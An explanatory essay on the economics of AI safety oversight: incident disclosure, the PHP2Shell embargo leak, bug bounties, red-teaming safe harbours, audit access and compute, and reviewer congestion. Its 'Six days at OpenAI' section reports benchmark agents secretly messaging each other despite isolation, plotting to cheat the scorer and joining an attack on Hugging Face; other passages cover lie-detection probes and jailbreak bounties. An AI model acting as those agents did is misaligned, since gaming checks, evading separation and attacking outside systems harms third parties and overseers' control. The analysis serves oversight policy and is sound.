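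OpenAI made the change under pressure. It had confirmed its role in an incident involving a German wiki that AI agents had filled, and then promised a disclosure framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. In Curi (2026), *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, welcomed the companies' efforts but objected that they depend on goodwill. A company could abandon a voluntary procedure just when it has something serious to report.

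The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, gives signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report some other serious harms. But these reports go to the authorities rather than the public, and the wiki incident didn't clearly fit either category.

Mandatory reporting could also discourage voluntary sharing. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will tell one another less if doing so exposes them to reporting requirements. This is plausible, though the Forum's own members would have to report. A rule could avoid much of the problem by basing the duty to report on what happened, whether or not the company had told its peers.

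Governments and companies have also promised to alert one another to serious incidents. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, but the agreement sets no deadlines for sharing alerts, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, didn't sign, and neither did the United States or China.

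### A leak one day before the fix

Staged disclosure means telling the people who can repair a flaw first and everyone else later. It faced a difficult test in October 2026, when PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, needed emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models.

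The people who knew about the flaws in PHP were supposed to stay silent until Thursday, October 22. The secret came out two days early through an anonymous post, screenshots and a short video, according to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026). A security company then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, and PHP responded by releasing the fixes on Wednesday.

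The leak was in some ways worse than full publication. Daubois writes that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details, and left out the real stopgap. Website owners had good reason to panic but little information about how to protect themselves. Some, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites.

Attackers may have had a head start even without the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that mass activity began soon after the fixes were released. However, an attempt isn't a successful break-in. By October 26 attacks had succeeded on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media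 UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

One company, Chainguard, shipped fixes before the agreed date. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports don't hold up and the decision was wrong. An early fix protects a company's own customers, but it can also show attackers which code to study while everyone else is still exposed. The company gets most of the benefit and bears little of the harm. The disagreement about the reports matters because an early fix does less damage if attackers already know about the flaw.

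Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a few maintainers had known about one of the bugs for two years. This doesn't prove that they were reckless, because they may not have known how dangerous it was. But secrecy protects users only if somebody is working on a repair. If attackers had a 5% chance of finding the flaw each month, they would have had about a 70% chance of finding it within two years.

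Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response to the flaws was an overreaction. We can't tell from the number of successful attacks, because rapid patching would have kept it low even if the danger was great. The secrecy had one clear benefit, which was that the fixes were nearly ready when the news leaked, so the PHP team had to move the release by only a day.

### A flaw that takes years to fix

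Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in cryptographic methods used on the internet. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so no patch can remove them. Organisations have to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that the companies say are unaffected.

The companies told the US government about the weaknesses first. On December 2 the National Security Agency urged a faster move to the replacement methods, but the companies have not published how they found the weaknesses or exactly when. The public could learn the remedy without the details of the flaw because the replacement methods already existed and don't reveal the weaknesses, whereas a software fix often reveals what was wrong.

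Speed matters more here than it did for PHP. At the same 5% monthly risk, keeping the secret for six months causes an expected harm of 13, but keeping it for three years causes 42, almost as much as publishing at once. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Completing the move won't protect messages that someone has already copied and stored.

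On November 30, Anthropic openly published another set of cryptographic findings, this time on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum methods. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, writes that the proposed attack would need astronomical quantum computing resources to threaten systems in use today. Publication therefore did little harm and let other researchers check the work. Treating the two sets of findings differently is consistent with the arithmetic of the example.

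According to Digg (2026), summarising a New York Times report, the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that cryptography owes much of its strength to open scrutiny.

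Suppose an adversary will find a weakness in 24 months, and replacing the vulnerable systems takes 12. If defenders find it today, they can finish the replacement with a year to spare. If they first pause their research for 18 months, they finish six months too late. But if the adversary could make the discovery only by stealing the defenders' results or their AI model, a pause might help. Goldwasser's argument is therefore strongest when rivals are close behind. Outsiders can't easily judge how close rivals are, partly because the companies are withholding their discovery timelines.

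She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it. US authorities agree with the companies that there is no immediate, widespread threat. Independent cryptographers can't check that judgement until they see the findings.

### Paying outsiders to search

Companies can also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. A bounty works best when a flaw affects only the company that pays. Google, for example, gets most of the benefit from repairing a flaw in its own website. In the example of the five labs, no single lab would pay more than 3 for a finding that costs 4. Two labs could pay 2 each and both gain, but each would prefer that others paid. Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models pose the same problem.

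There is good evidence that higher payments attract better reports. In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio et al., 2025) compares reports from before and after the change, covering 957 flaws from 2023 and 2024. After the change, Google received reports of about three more flaws a month in the most sensitive systems. Reports that reviewers considered exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and the average payment for them rose from about $5,100 to $13,000.

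The response was weaker for the broader group of flaws with high or critical severity. Payments for these flaws more than tripled, but their number rose by only 55%. Two other Google programmes that hadn't raised their rewards saw no significant change, which makes it more likely that the higher rewards caused the increase. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, still warn that something else could have contributed. The sample of the most valuable flaws is also small.

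The higher rewards didn't noticeably increase the number of newcomers, but they attracted a small group of very productive ones. Experienced participants also found more of the valuable flaws. Some of the newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost some of what Google gained. The data predate the surge of low-quality AI-written reports in 2025, which made reviewing much more expensive.

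A bounty may pay people to keep a flaw secret as well as to find it. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a reliable way past its biology safeguards and required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy makes sense for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, but it also keeps other developers from learning about a flaw that their models may share.

### Protecting people who look without permission

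Some outsiders test AI systems without joining any programme. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) warned that developers' terms of service can forbid the methods needed for such testing. A researcher who breaks the terms could lose access to the model or face a lawsuit.

Suppose a researcher would earn 5 for a flaw that costs 4 to find, but faces a 5% chance of a penalty of 40. The expected penalty is 2, so the researcher would lose 1 on average by searching. The developer could make the search worthwhile by raising the reward above 6, or by promising not to punish honest testing, which may cost it almost nothing.

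Longpre and colleagues propose that developers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. Access programmes for selected researchers are a partial substitute, but they let the developer choose who tests its system.

One objection is that attackers could claim to be researchers. A promise can exclude people who steal data, harm users or publish a flaw before the developer has time to respond. These exclusions are harder to apply during testing, when an honest tester and an attacker may send the same requests. Registering testers in advance would help, ideally with an independent body so that developers couldn't turn away researchers they disliked.

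### Who is left outside

The leading Chinese developers, most smaller companies and academic researchers are outside the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It also wants to distribute some safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

Leaving outside developers out can undermine staged disclosure. Suppose three of them have models with the same flaw, and publishing it before they repair it would do harm of 10 to each developer's users. If the group repairs only its own models and then publishes, it does harm of 30 to the outsiders' users. Warning the three in confidence would add only 3.75 in expected harm, at the earlier rate of 1.25 per lab. But if one of them had a 30% chance of leaking the warning, telling that developer would add 15 in expected harm, and the group might reasonably leave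 it out.

Even a warning may not be enough for developers that let anyone download their models. They can release a repaired version, but they can't change the copies people already have, so there may never be a time when everyone has the fix and publishing the flaw is safe.

Ordinary software has better arrangements for warning outsiders about flaws. The June 2026 executive order set up a clearinghouse in which the US government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure will work together to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Participation is voluntary, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Software flaws also receive public identifiers, called CVE numbers, so everyone can tell which flaw a warning refers to.

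Flaws in a model's behaviour often fall outside these arrangements. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* excludes jailbreaks and sends people who find them to separate channels. A researcher who discovers a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may have to report it five times, under five sets of rules. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman et al., 2025) proposes a standard report form and a central body to pass each report to every developer it affects. Such a body could reach developers that belong to no sharing group, but it would also hold a collection of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal.

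## Compute and model access for outside audits

A body that passes on reports of flaws needs someone to find them first. Outside auditors do part of this work by examining a developer's models and safety practices and reporting what they find. They need computing time to run tests and analyse the results, and they need the developer to give them access.

Chip time is a private good, but access to a model is more like a club good. Many auditors can question a model at once without reducing each other's access, except by using chip time, but the developer can refuse any of them. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in September, while promising "wide-ranging access" to a different organisation.

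Access can also mean time with the developer's staff, which is as rivalrous as chip time. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo said that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none.

A published audit is a public good because any number of customers, regulators and rival developers can read it for free.

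### Why auditors buy too little computing time

Suppose a thorough audit costs 30: 10 for chip time and 20 for staff. Twenty organisations use the model, and each would gain 3 from reading the results. The audit is worth 60 to them together, but none will pay 30 for a gain of 3. An auditor that can't recover its costs won't do the audit, so it won't rent the chips either.

The market for chips works in this example, since anyone who pays the going rate gets an hour of chip time. The auditor can't afford that rate because readers get the report for free and so don't pay for its inputs. Economists call the demand for an input derived demand because it depends on what buyers will pay for the final product. Underprovision of published audits therefore leads to too little spending on everything that goes into them.

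Cheaper chips alone would not solve this, because even if chip time were free, the audit would still cost 20 and be worth only 3 to each reader.

The auditor could sell the report to subscribers instead. Twenty subscriptions at 2 each would raise 40, but people who have never used the model and might still be harmed by its failures would learn nothing. The developer could also pay for the report. If a favorable report would bring it 35 in extra sales, it would be willing to commission one, but it would have little reason to pay for the tests most likely to embarrass it.

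### Can data and computing power replace access?

Debates about audits usually concern how much of a model outsiders may see. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) examines whether more data or computing power can make up for an auditor's limited access.

The researchers train a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. The probe receives the information an auditor would have and gives a verdict, such as whether a chatbot's reply is a lie, which the researchers score against the known answer. They repeat this for many combinations of three resources: how much of the model the probe can see, how many queries it gets, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it has, which is their measure of compute. They try different probe designs and keep the best score for each combination, because a bad design could make a resource look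 useless.

They then draw curves through the combinations of access and number of queries that produce equally good audits, like contour lines on a map. If a curve runs from high access with few queries to low access with many queries, an auditor can make up for less access with more queries. If it runs parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the audit.

At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's final answer. The next level adds the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer. Further levels add the model's intermediate calculations, or hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input.

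| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect answers that the developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | Four language models (Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B) | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

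In the fairness task, extra access reduced the average error in estimating the gap, which ranges from 0 to 1, by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. It makes sense that access helped so little, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. An auditor who can't see inside the model should ask for more queries.

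The swapped answers gave the opposite result. Here a dishonest developer reports the model's answer to a different input, chosen so that the prediction changes but still looks plausible. The measure is the chance that the probe rates a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only the final prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however many queries or parameters it had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the prediction.

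Results for lie detection fell in between. The researchers used transcripts in which a language model judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035.

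The scores behind these averages differed by model. With only the text of the replies, the score was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral, though for Mistral more data could make up for the lack of access to hidden layers. A rule that grants every auditor the same level of access could therefore provide more than is needed for one model and too little for another.

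The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, models under pressure chose a different answer from the one they gave in neutral conditions, and the probes' scores on Llama and Mistral were slightly below 0.5. More training data usually made performance on new lies a little worse, perhaps because the probes learned the peculiarities of the old ones. This is a serious weakness for safety audits, since a dangerous model may lie in a way nobody has catalogued.

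The study is more useful for showing that the best mix of resources depends on the question than for setting exact exchange rates. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and learned from synthetic data. The language models are much larger, but the researchers tested them on a single benchmark of lies. The contour plots show the best of 64 runs on the test set, which inflates the results, as picking the best of 27 model variants does. A real auditor also wouldn't have all the correct labels needed to train a probe.

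The finding that larger probes rarely help also concerns only a narrow kind of compute, so it is little evidence about whether auditors could manage with smaller computing budgets. A probe with 30,000 parameters costs almost nothing to train, whereas an auditor of AI agents may have to pay for thousands of long test runs.

### What the tests cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project to test AI agents under standard conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or slightly less than $2 per run. A university group could afford this once, but might struggle to repeat it for every new model.

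Investigating what agents did can cost far more. When three outside researchers examined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, they used about $400,000 in computing credits in six days. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). That is about $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went to other analysis.

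Testing the newest models has become more expensive even though AI keeps getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance on a benchmark has fallen by a factor of five to ten per year, but that much of the progress in top performance has come from more expensive models. Suppose the best model scores 60% on a test that costs $1,000 to run. A year later, a smaller model might score 60% for $200, while the new best model scores 80%, works much longer on each question and costs $3,000 to test. An auditor who wants to know whether the new best model is dangerous then pays $2,000 more than the year before, even though a customer who needs only last year's level of ability saves $800.

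### Who pays for audits

Developers pay for many audits of their own models. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, although Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among evaluators' needs and rules out holding equity in the company they assess. A fee creates a milder conflict of interest than equity, but an evaluator that wants another contract still has a reason to please its client.

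METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, doesn't accept payment from developers for its independent assessments and seeks donations instead. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company and combine the results into public reports on the whole industry. No single client would have much reason to pay for that. METR does accept free computing credits from the companies it assesses. This is a sensible compromise, since the credits probably cost the developer less than their list price and METR can't use them to pay its staff, but a developer that supplies the credits can also limit them.

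Government institutes do some testing at public expense, and grants support research on audit methods. Goyal and colleagues' study received a grant from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. An auditor without any of these sources has to pay for tests itself, so it will probably choose cheap ones. The simple prediction that there would be no audits is therefore wrong, as it was for public radio, but total spending may still be far from what audits are worth.

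### Six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark on its own models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to cheat the benchmark's automatic scorer. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, apparently to look for clues to how the scorer worked.

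OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. They agreed on seven questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide it. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the company's plans to prevent another one. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

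The original plan was for two days on site. The researchers initially had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a second set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first. It also raised their rate limit for its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute.

The extra access substantially changed the report. For example, the researchers had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Other requests were unsuccessful. The researchers couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and withheld from its own researchers too.

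The researchers also couldn't read everything they received, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned were often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models that had taken part in the incident, and produced well over a thousand pages. More computing time helped the researchers search the records, but they still had to decide which findings to trust.

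OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased others, but they wrote that the report discloses any other removals important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged worrying that a harsh process might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and said this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. Auditors who need a developer's invitation have to consider how their work will affect future invitations, though these researchers stood by their conclusions.

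### Who decides what the public reads

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding evaluators in frontier developers, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. He said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

Both companies privately wanted more control, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators could expose trade secrets or take them to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

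Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that the companies sought strict control until at least October 5, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when the cuts are large.

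Developers have a reasonable case for limiting access. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as how it trains its models and how much compute it uses. It prefers to show this information to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions. Goyal and colleagues, who favour giving auditors adequate resources, acknowledge that even ordinary access can let outsiders copy parts of a model or extract its training data. Leaking secrets to rivals could also speed up the AI race that many safety researchers worry about.

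The evidence most useful to an auditor may also be the most useful to a competitor. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed computing and staffing data and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

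METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR's main conclusions are still a public good because anyone can read them, but the redacted evidence is a club good with two members, Anthropic and METR. Outsiders would particularly benefit from seeing that evidence because the estimate is so uncertain and they might interpret the evidence differently.

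Some audits lose less than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states in its summary that it mentions all important redactions. METR's right to disclose redactions matters because readers who know that much of the evidence is missing can trust a report less.

The case for accepting redaction depends on whether the developer can refuse an audit. Suppose readers gain 10 from an audit's conclusions and another 6 from the evidence. The developer gains 5 in credibility, but would lose 8 if its rivals saw the evidence. If it can refuse, it will agree to an audit only if it may redact the evidence, so allowing redaction gives readers 10 instead of nothing. A law that required a full report would give readers 16 and leave the developer 3 worse off than with no audit. Some of the developer's loss would be a gain for its rivals,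 so the loss to society could be smaller, unless faster rivals made the race more dangerous.

Amodei says that Anthropic couldn't redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A neutral referee could read the disputed passages and decide whether they contain a real secret, but the developer would then have to trust the referee too.

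Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, makes the broader objection that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026, written in a personal capacity). The science of measuring loss-of-control risk is young, and auditors have no settled methods to apply. If she is right, publishing only conclusions does more harm in AI safety auditing than in financial auditing, where readers at least know which rules the accountants followed.

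### What a two-lab ban would do

An evaluator's hours are rivalrous under any rules, but a ban on working at two labs at once would make them more so. Suppose four labs each want two evaluators for half of their working time. Without a ban, four full-time people could fill all eight posts. With one, the labs would need eight people, and other labs couldn't use the remaining half of each person's time. If only six people were qualified, the ban would leave two posts unfilled. Qualified evaluators are already scarce, so this is a real drawback.

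A ban would also waste knowledge that is not rivalrous, because an evaluator who has learned to spot a problem at one lab can look for it at another. METR used this advantage in its report on four developers, since it could compare them over the same month.

The effect of the ban depends on whether it applies to individuals or whole organisations. METR could send separate teams to Anthropic and OpenAI under a ban on individuals, but an organisation-wide ban would force each evaluator to choose one client. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists METR among the four assessors that OpenAI signed up on November 16, a month after Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. This suggests that the companies haven't imposed an organisation-wide ban, unless the two assignments don't overlap. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choices but thinks the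 arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

An evaluator's internal rules could protect secrets with fewer drawbacks than a ban. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers have to trust METR to enforce this, but a ban also depends on trust, because an evaluator who moves to another lab next year will still remember what this year's employer was doing.

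Long postings at a single lab may also weaken an evaluator's independence. Chiodo worries that auditors who get a desk and go to Friday drinks will become friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. A ban would make this more likely because each evaluator would have only one set of colleagues.

### Mandated access, public compute and levies

A law can require developers to accept audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that, starting in January 2028, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. The EU's code of practice already asks signatories to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. Goyal and colleagues also mention a bill before the US Congress that would require audits of frontier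 developers.

Mandates would help most with questions that an auditor can't answer from outside. In the swapped-answers task, for instance, no number of extra queries could replace seeing what lay behind the final prediction. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify the combination of access, data and compute for each type of audit. That seems better than a general right to "adequate" access, which a developer could satisfy with a slow connection and a few queries.

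The Illinois law requires the developer to commission the audit, so the developer pays and presumably chooses the auditor. In the example of the audit that costs 30, this solves the free-rider problem but keeps the conflict of interest. Requiring only a summary may also leave most of the evidence private.

Public compute, meaning chip time that a government buys and lends to auditors, would reduce the cost in that example from 30 to 20. That is enough for auditors whose salaries come from donors or grants, but not for the rest. Public compute would be most useful for auditing models that anyone can download. When a developer keeps its model on its own machines, auditors can't run it on public chips without the developer's permission, but they could still use public compute to analyse the results. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, investigators could have used it to run another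 company's model over the transcripts as a check on GPT-5.6 Sol.

A levy on developers could cover the whole 30. Five developers would pay 6 each, and none could free-ride on the others. If a public body or an independent panel then chose the auditors, no auditor would depend on a particular developer for its next contract. The rate needn't be high. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $500,000 a year from a developer with revenue of $500 million, slightly more than the value of the credits used in the Hugging Face investigation.

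The panel would have to decide which audits are worth their cost without a market price to guide it. Developers would also lobby over its membership, since they would be paying for it. Even so, a levy combined with mandated access looks like the best of these options for closed models, because the levy would pay for work that readers won't fund and the mandate would let auditors do it without being invited by the developer.

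## The attention of researchers and reviewers

A levy can fund audits only if there are people to carry them out. Their attention is rivalrous whatever they work on, but whether it is excludable depends on who controls access to it.

A safety researcher's working time is a private good, because the employer controls it. Employers will probably bid against each other for it, with much of it going to the few that can pay the most. But anyone can take up reviewers' time by sending something to an open inbox, a conference's review queue or a software project's bug tracker. This makes reviewers' time a common-pool resource, which is likely to become congested.

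### A queue that anyone can join

Imagine a reviewer who can check 50 reports a week. However many arrive, 20 describe real flaws and the rest are worthless. If 50 arrive, the reviewer finds all 20 flaws. If 200 arrive, the reviewer can check only a quarter of them and, choosing at random, finds about 5 of the flaws.

An extra report displaces no others as long as the total is 50 or fewer. Above 50, the expected number of flaws found is 20 × 50/N, where N is the number of reports. At 200 reports, one more worthless report lowers the expected number by about 0.025. If finding a flaw is worth $10,000 to the software's users, the extra report costs them about $250. The sender bears almost none of that cost and can have an AI system write the report for very little money, so even a tiny chance of a reward makes it worth sending.

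A reviewer who saves unread reports for later finds flaws late instead of missing them. The backlog grows by 150 reports a week, so after ten weeks the reviewer would need another 30 weeks to clear it.

### AI-written reports at curl

The best-documented congestion is in open-source software. The program curl, which transfers data and has billions of installations, used to pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. During 2025 it received a large number of worthless reports written by AI. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that described a crash that never happened, in a function that didn't exist. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* describes seven submissions within sixteen hours in January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, ended the bounty on February 1 to remove the incentive to send worthless reports.

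Junk reports have since almost disappeared, but the volume of submissions remains high. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that submissions in the spring came about twice as fast as in 2025, and that 15 to 16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. In a May post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg put the rate at more than one report a day and said he was working more than ever. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer. In one April week, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, seven reports yielded one confirmed vulnerability. At one working day per report, assessing those seven would take one person more than a full working week.

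Ending the bounty probably did little to improve the reports. Stenberg told etn.se (*New problem*) that better AI tools were the main reason, and that countless other projects had seen the same change. Linux kernel maintainers, for example, say they are "completely overwhelmed" by newly found vulnerabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

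An excess of good reports needs a different remedy from an excess of junk. If 80 of the 200 reports in the example describe real flaws, the reviewer finds 20 a week, as many as before the number of reports rose, but the other 60 good reports go unread. Attackers with the same AI tools may find those flaws too. Discouraging reports would then hide the shortage of people to review software that everyone uses for free. Maintainers can't simply ignore AI-written reports either, because that would leave users exposed to real vulnerabilities, as Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026). The October release of curl fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and the project brought it forward by a few weeks because one was serious, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

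Maintainers also have to review ordinary code contributions. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming code changes were low-quality or AI-generated, rising to close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. This category includes good AI-written code, so it overstates the amount of low-quality code. But larger projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, and their maintainers' top concern was burnout.

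AI speeds up reviewing as well as writing, but perhaps not by as much. Respondents who use AI said it roughly halved the time they spend writing code and cut review time by more than 40%. At those rates, a person can submit twice as much code in the same time, but a reviewer can check only about two thirds more.

### What hurdles do to honest reporters

Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform, reported that its queue grew by 334% over three weeks. To try to shorten their queues, bug bounty platforms now require deposits, cap submissions and demand proof, which also makes reporting harder for honest researchers. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models how these rules affect the software vendors they are supposed to help.

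In the model, a vendor first posts a bounty for severe flaws. Expert researchers then join the programme until the expected payoff of the last one to join just covers the cost of taking part. Finally, the experts and a fixed number of attackers choose how hard to search. If an expert is the first to find a flaw, the vendor pays the bounty. If an attacker is first, the vendor suffers a breach. The vendor's cost is

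C = D + P + βS

where D is the expected damage from breaches, P is the expected bounty payments, and S is the experts' total search effort. The last symbol, β (beta), is the cost of processing the reports that one unit of effort generates.

A hurdle makes it harder to take part, so some experts leave. In the main numerical example, their number falls from about 26 to 9. Attackers don't file reports, so they don't face the hurdle, and with fewer experts competing, they find more flaws first. Damage rises, while bounty payments and processing costs fall.

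| Processing burden (β) | Vendor's cost before the hurdle | Vendor's cost after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 |
| 0.4 | 16.8 | 15.7 |
| 0.8 | 20.5 | 17.2 |

In the example, where a vendor loses 30 from a breach, the hurdle starts to benefit the vendor when the processing burden, β, reaches about 0.21. This break-even point is higher for vendors with more to lose, and it falls to about 0.12 if a breach loses them only 10. A vendor with no processing burden loses 1.2 from the hurdle when the loss from a breach is 30, and 11 when it is 100.

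A platform could easily miss the harm, because averages per researcher improve while the vendor becomes less safe. The experts who stay face fewer rivals, so each one's chance of being the first to find a severe flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

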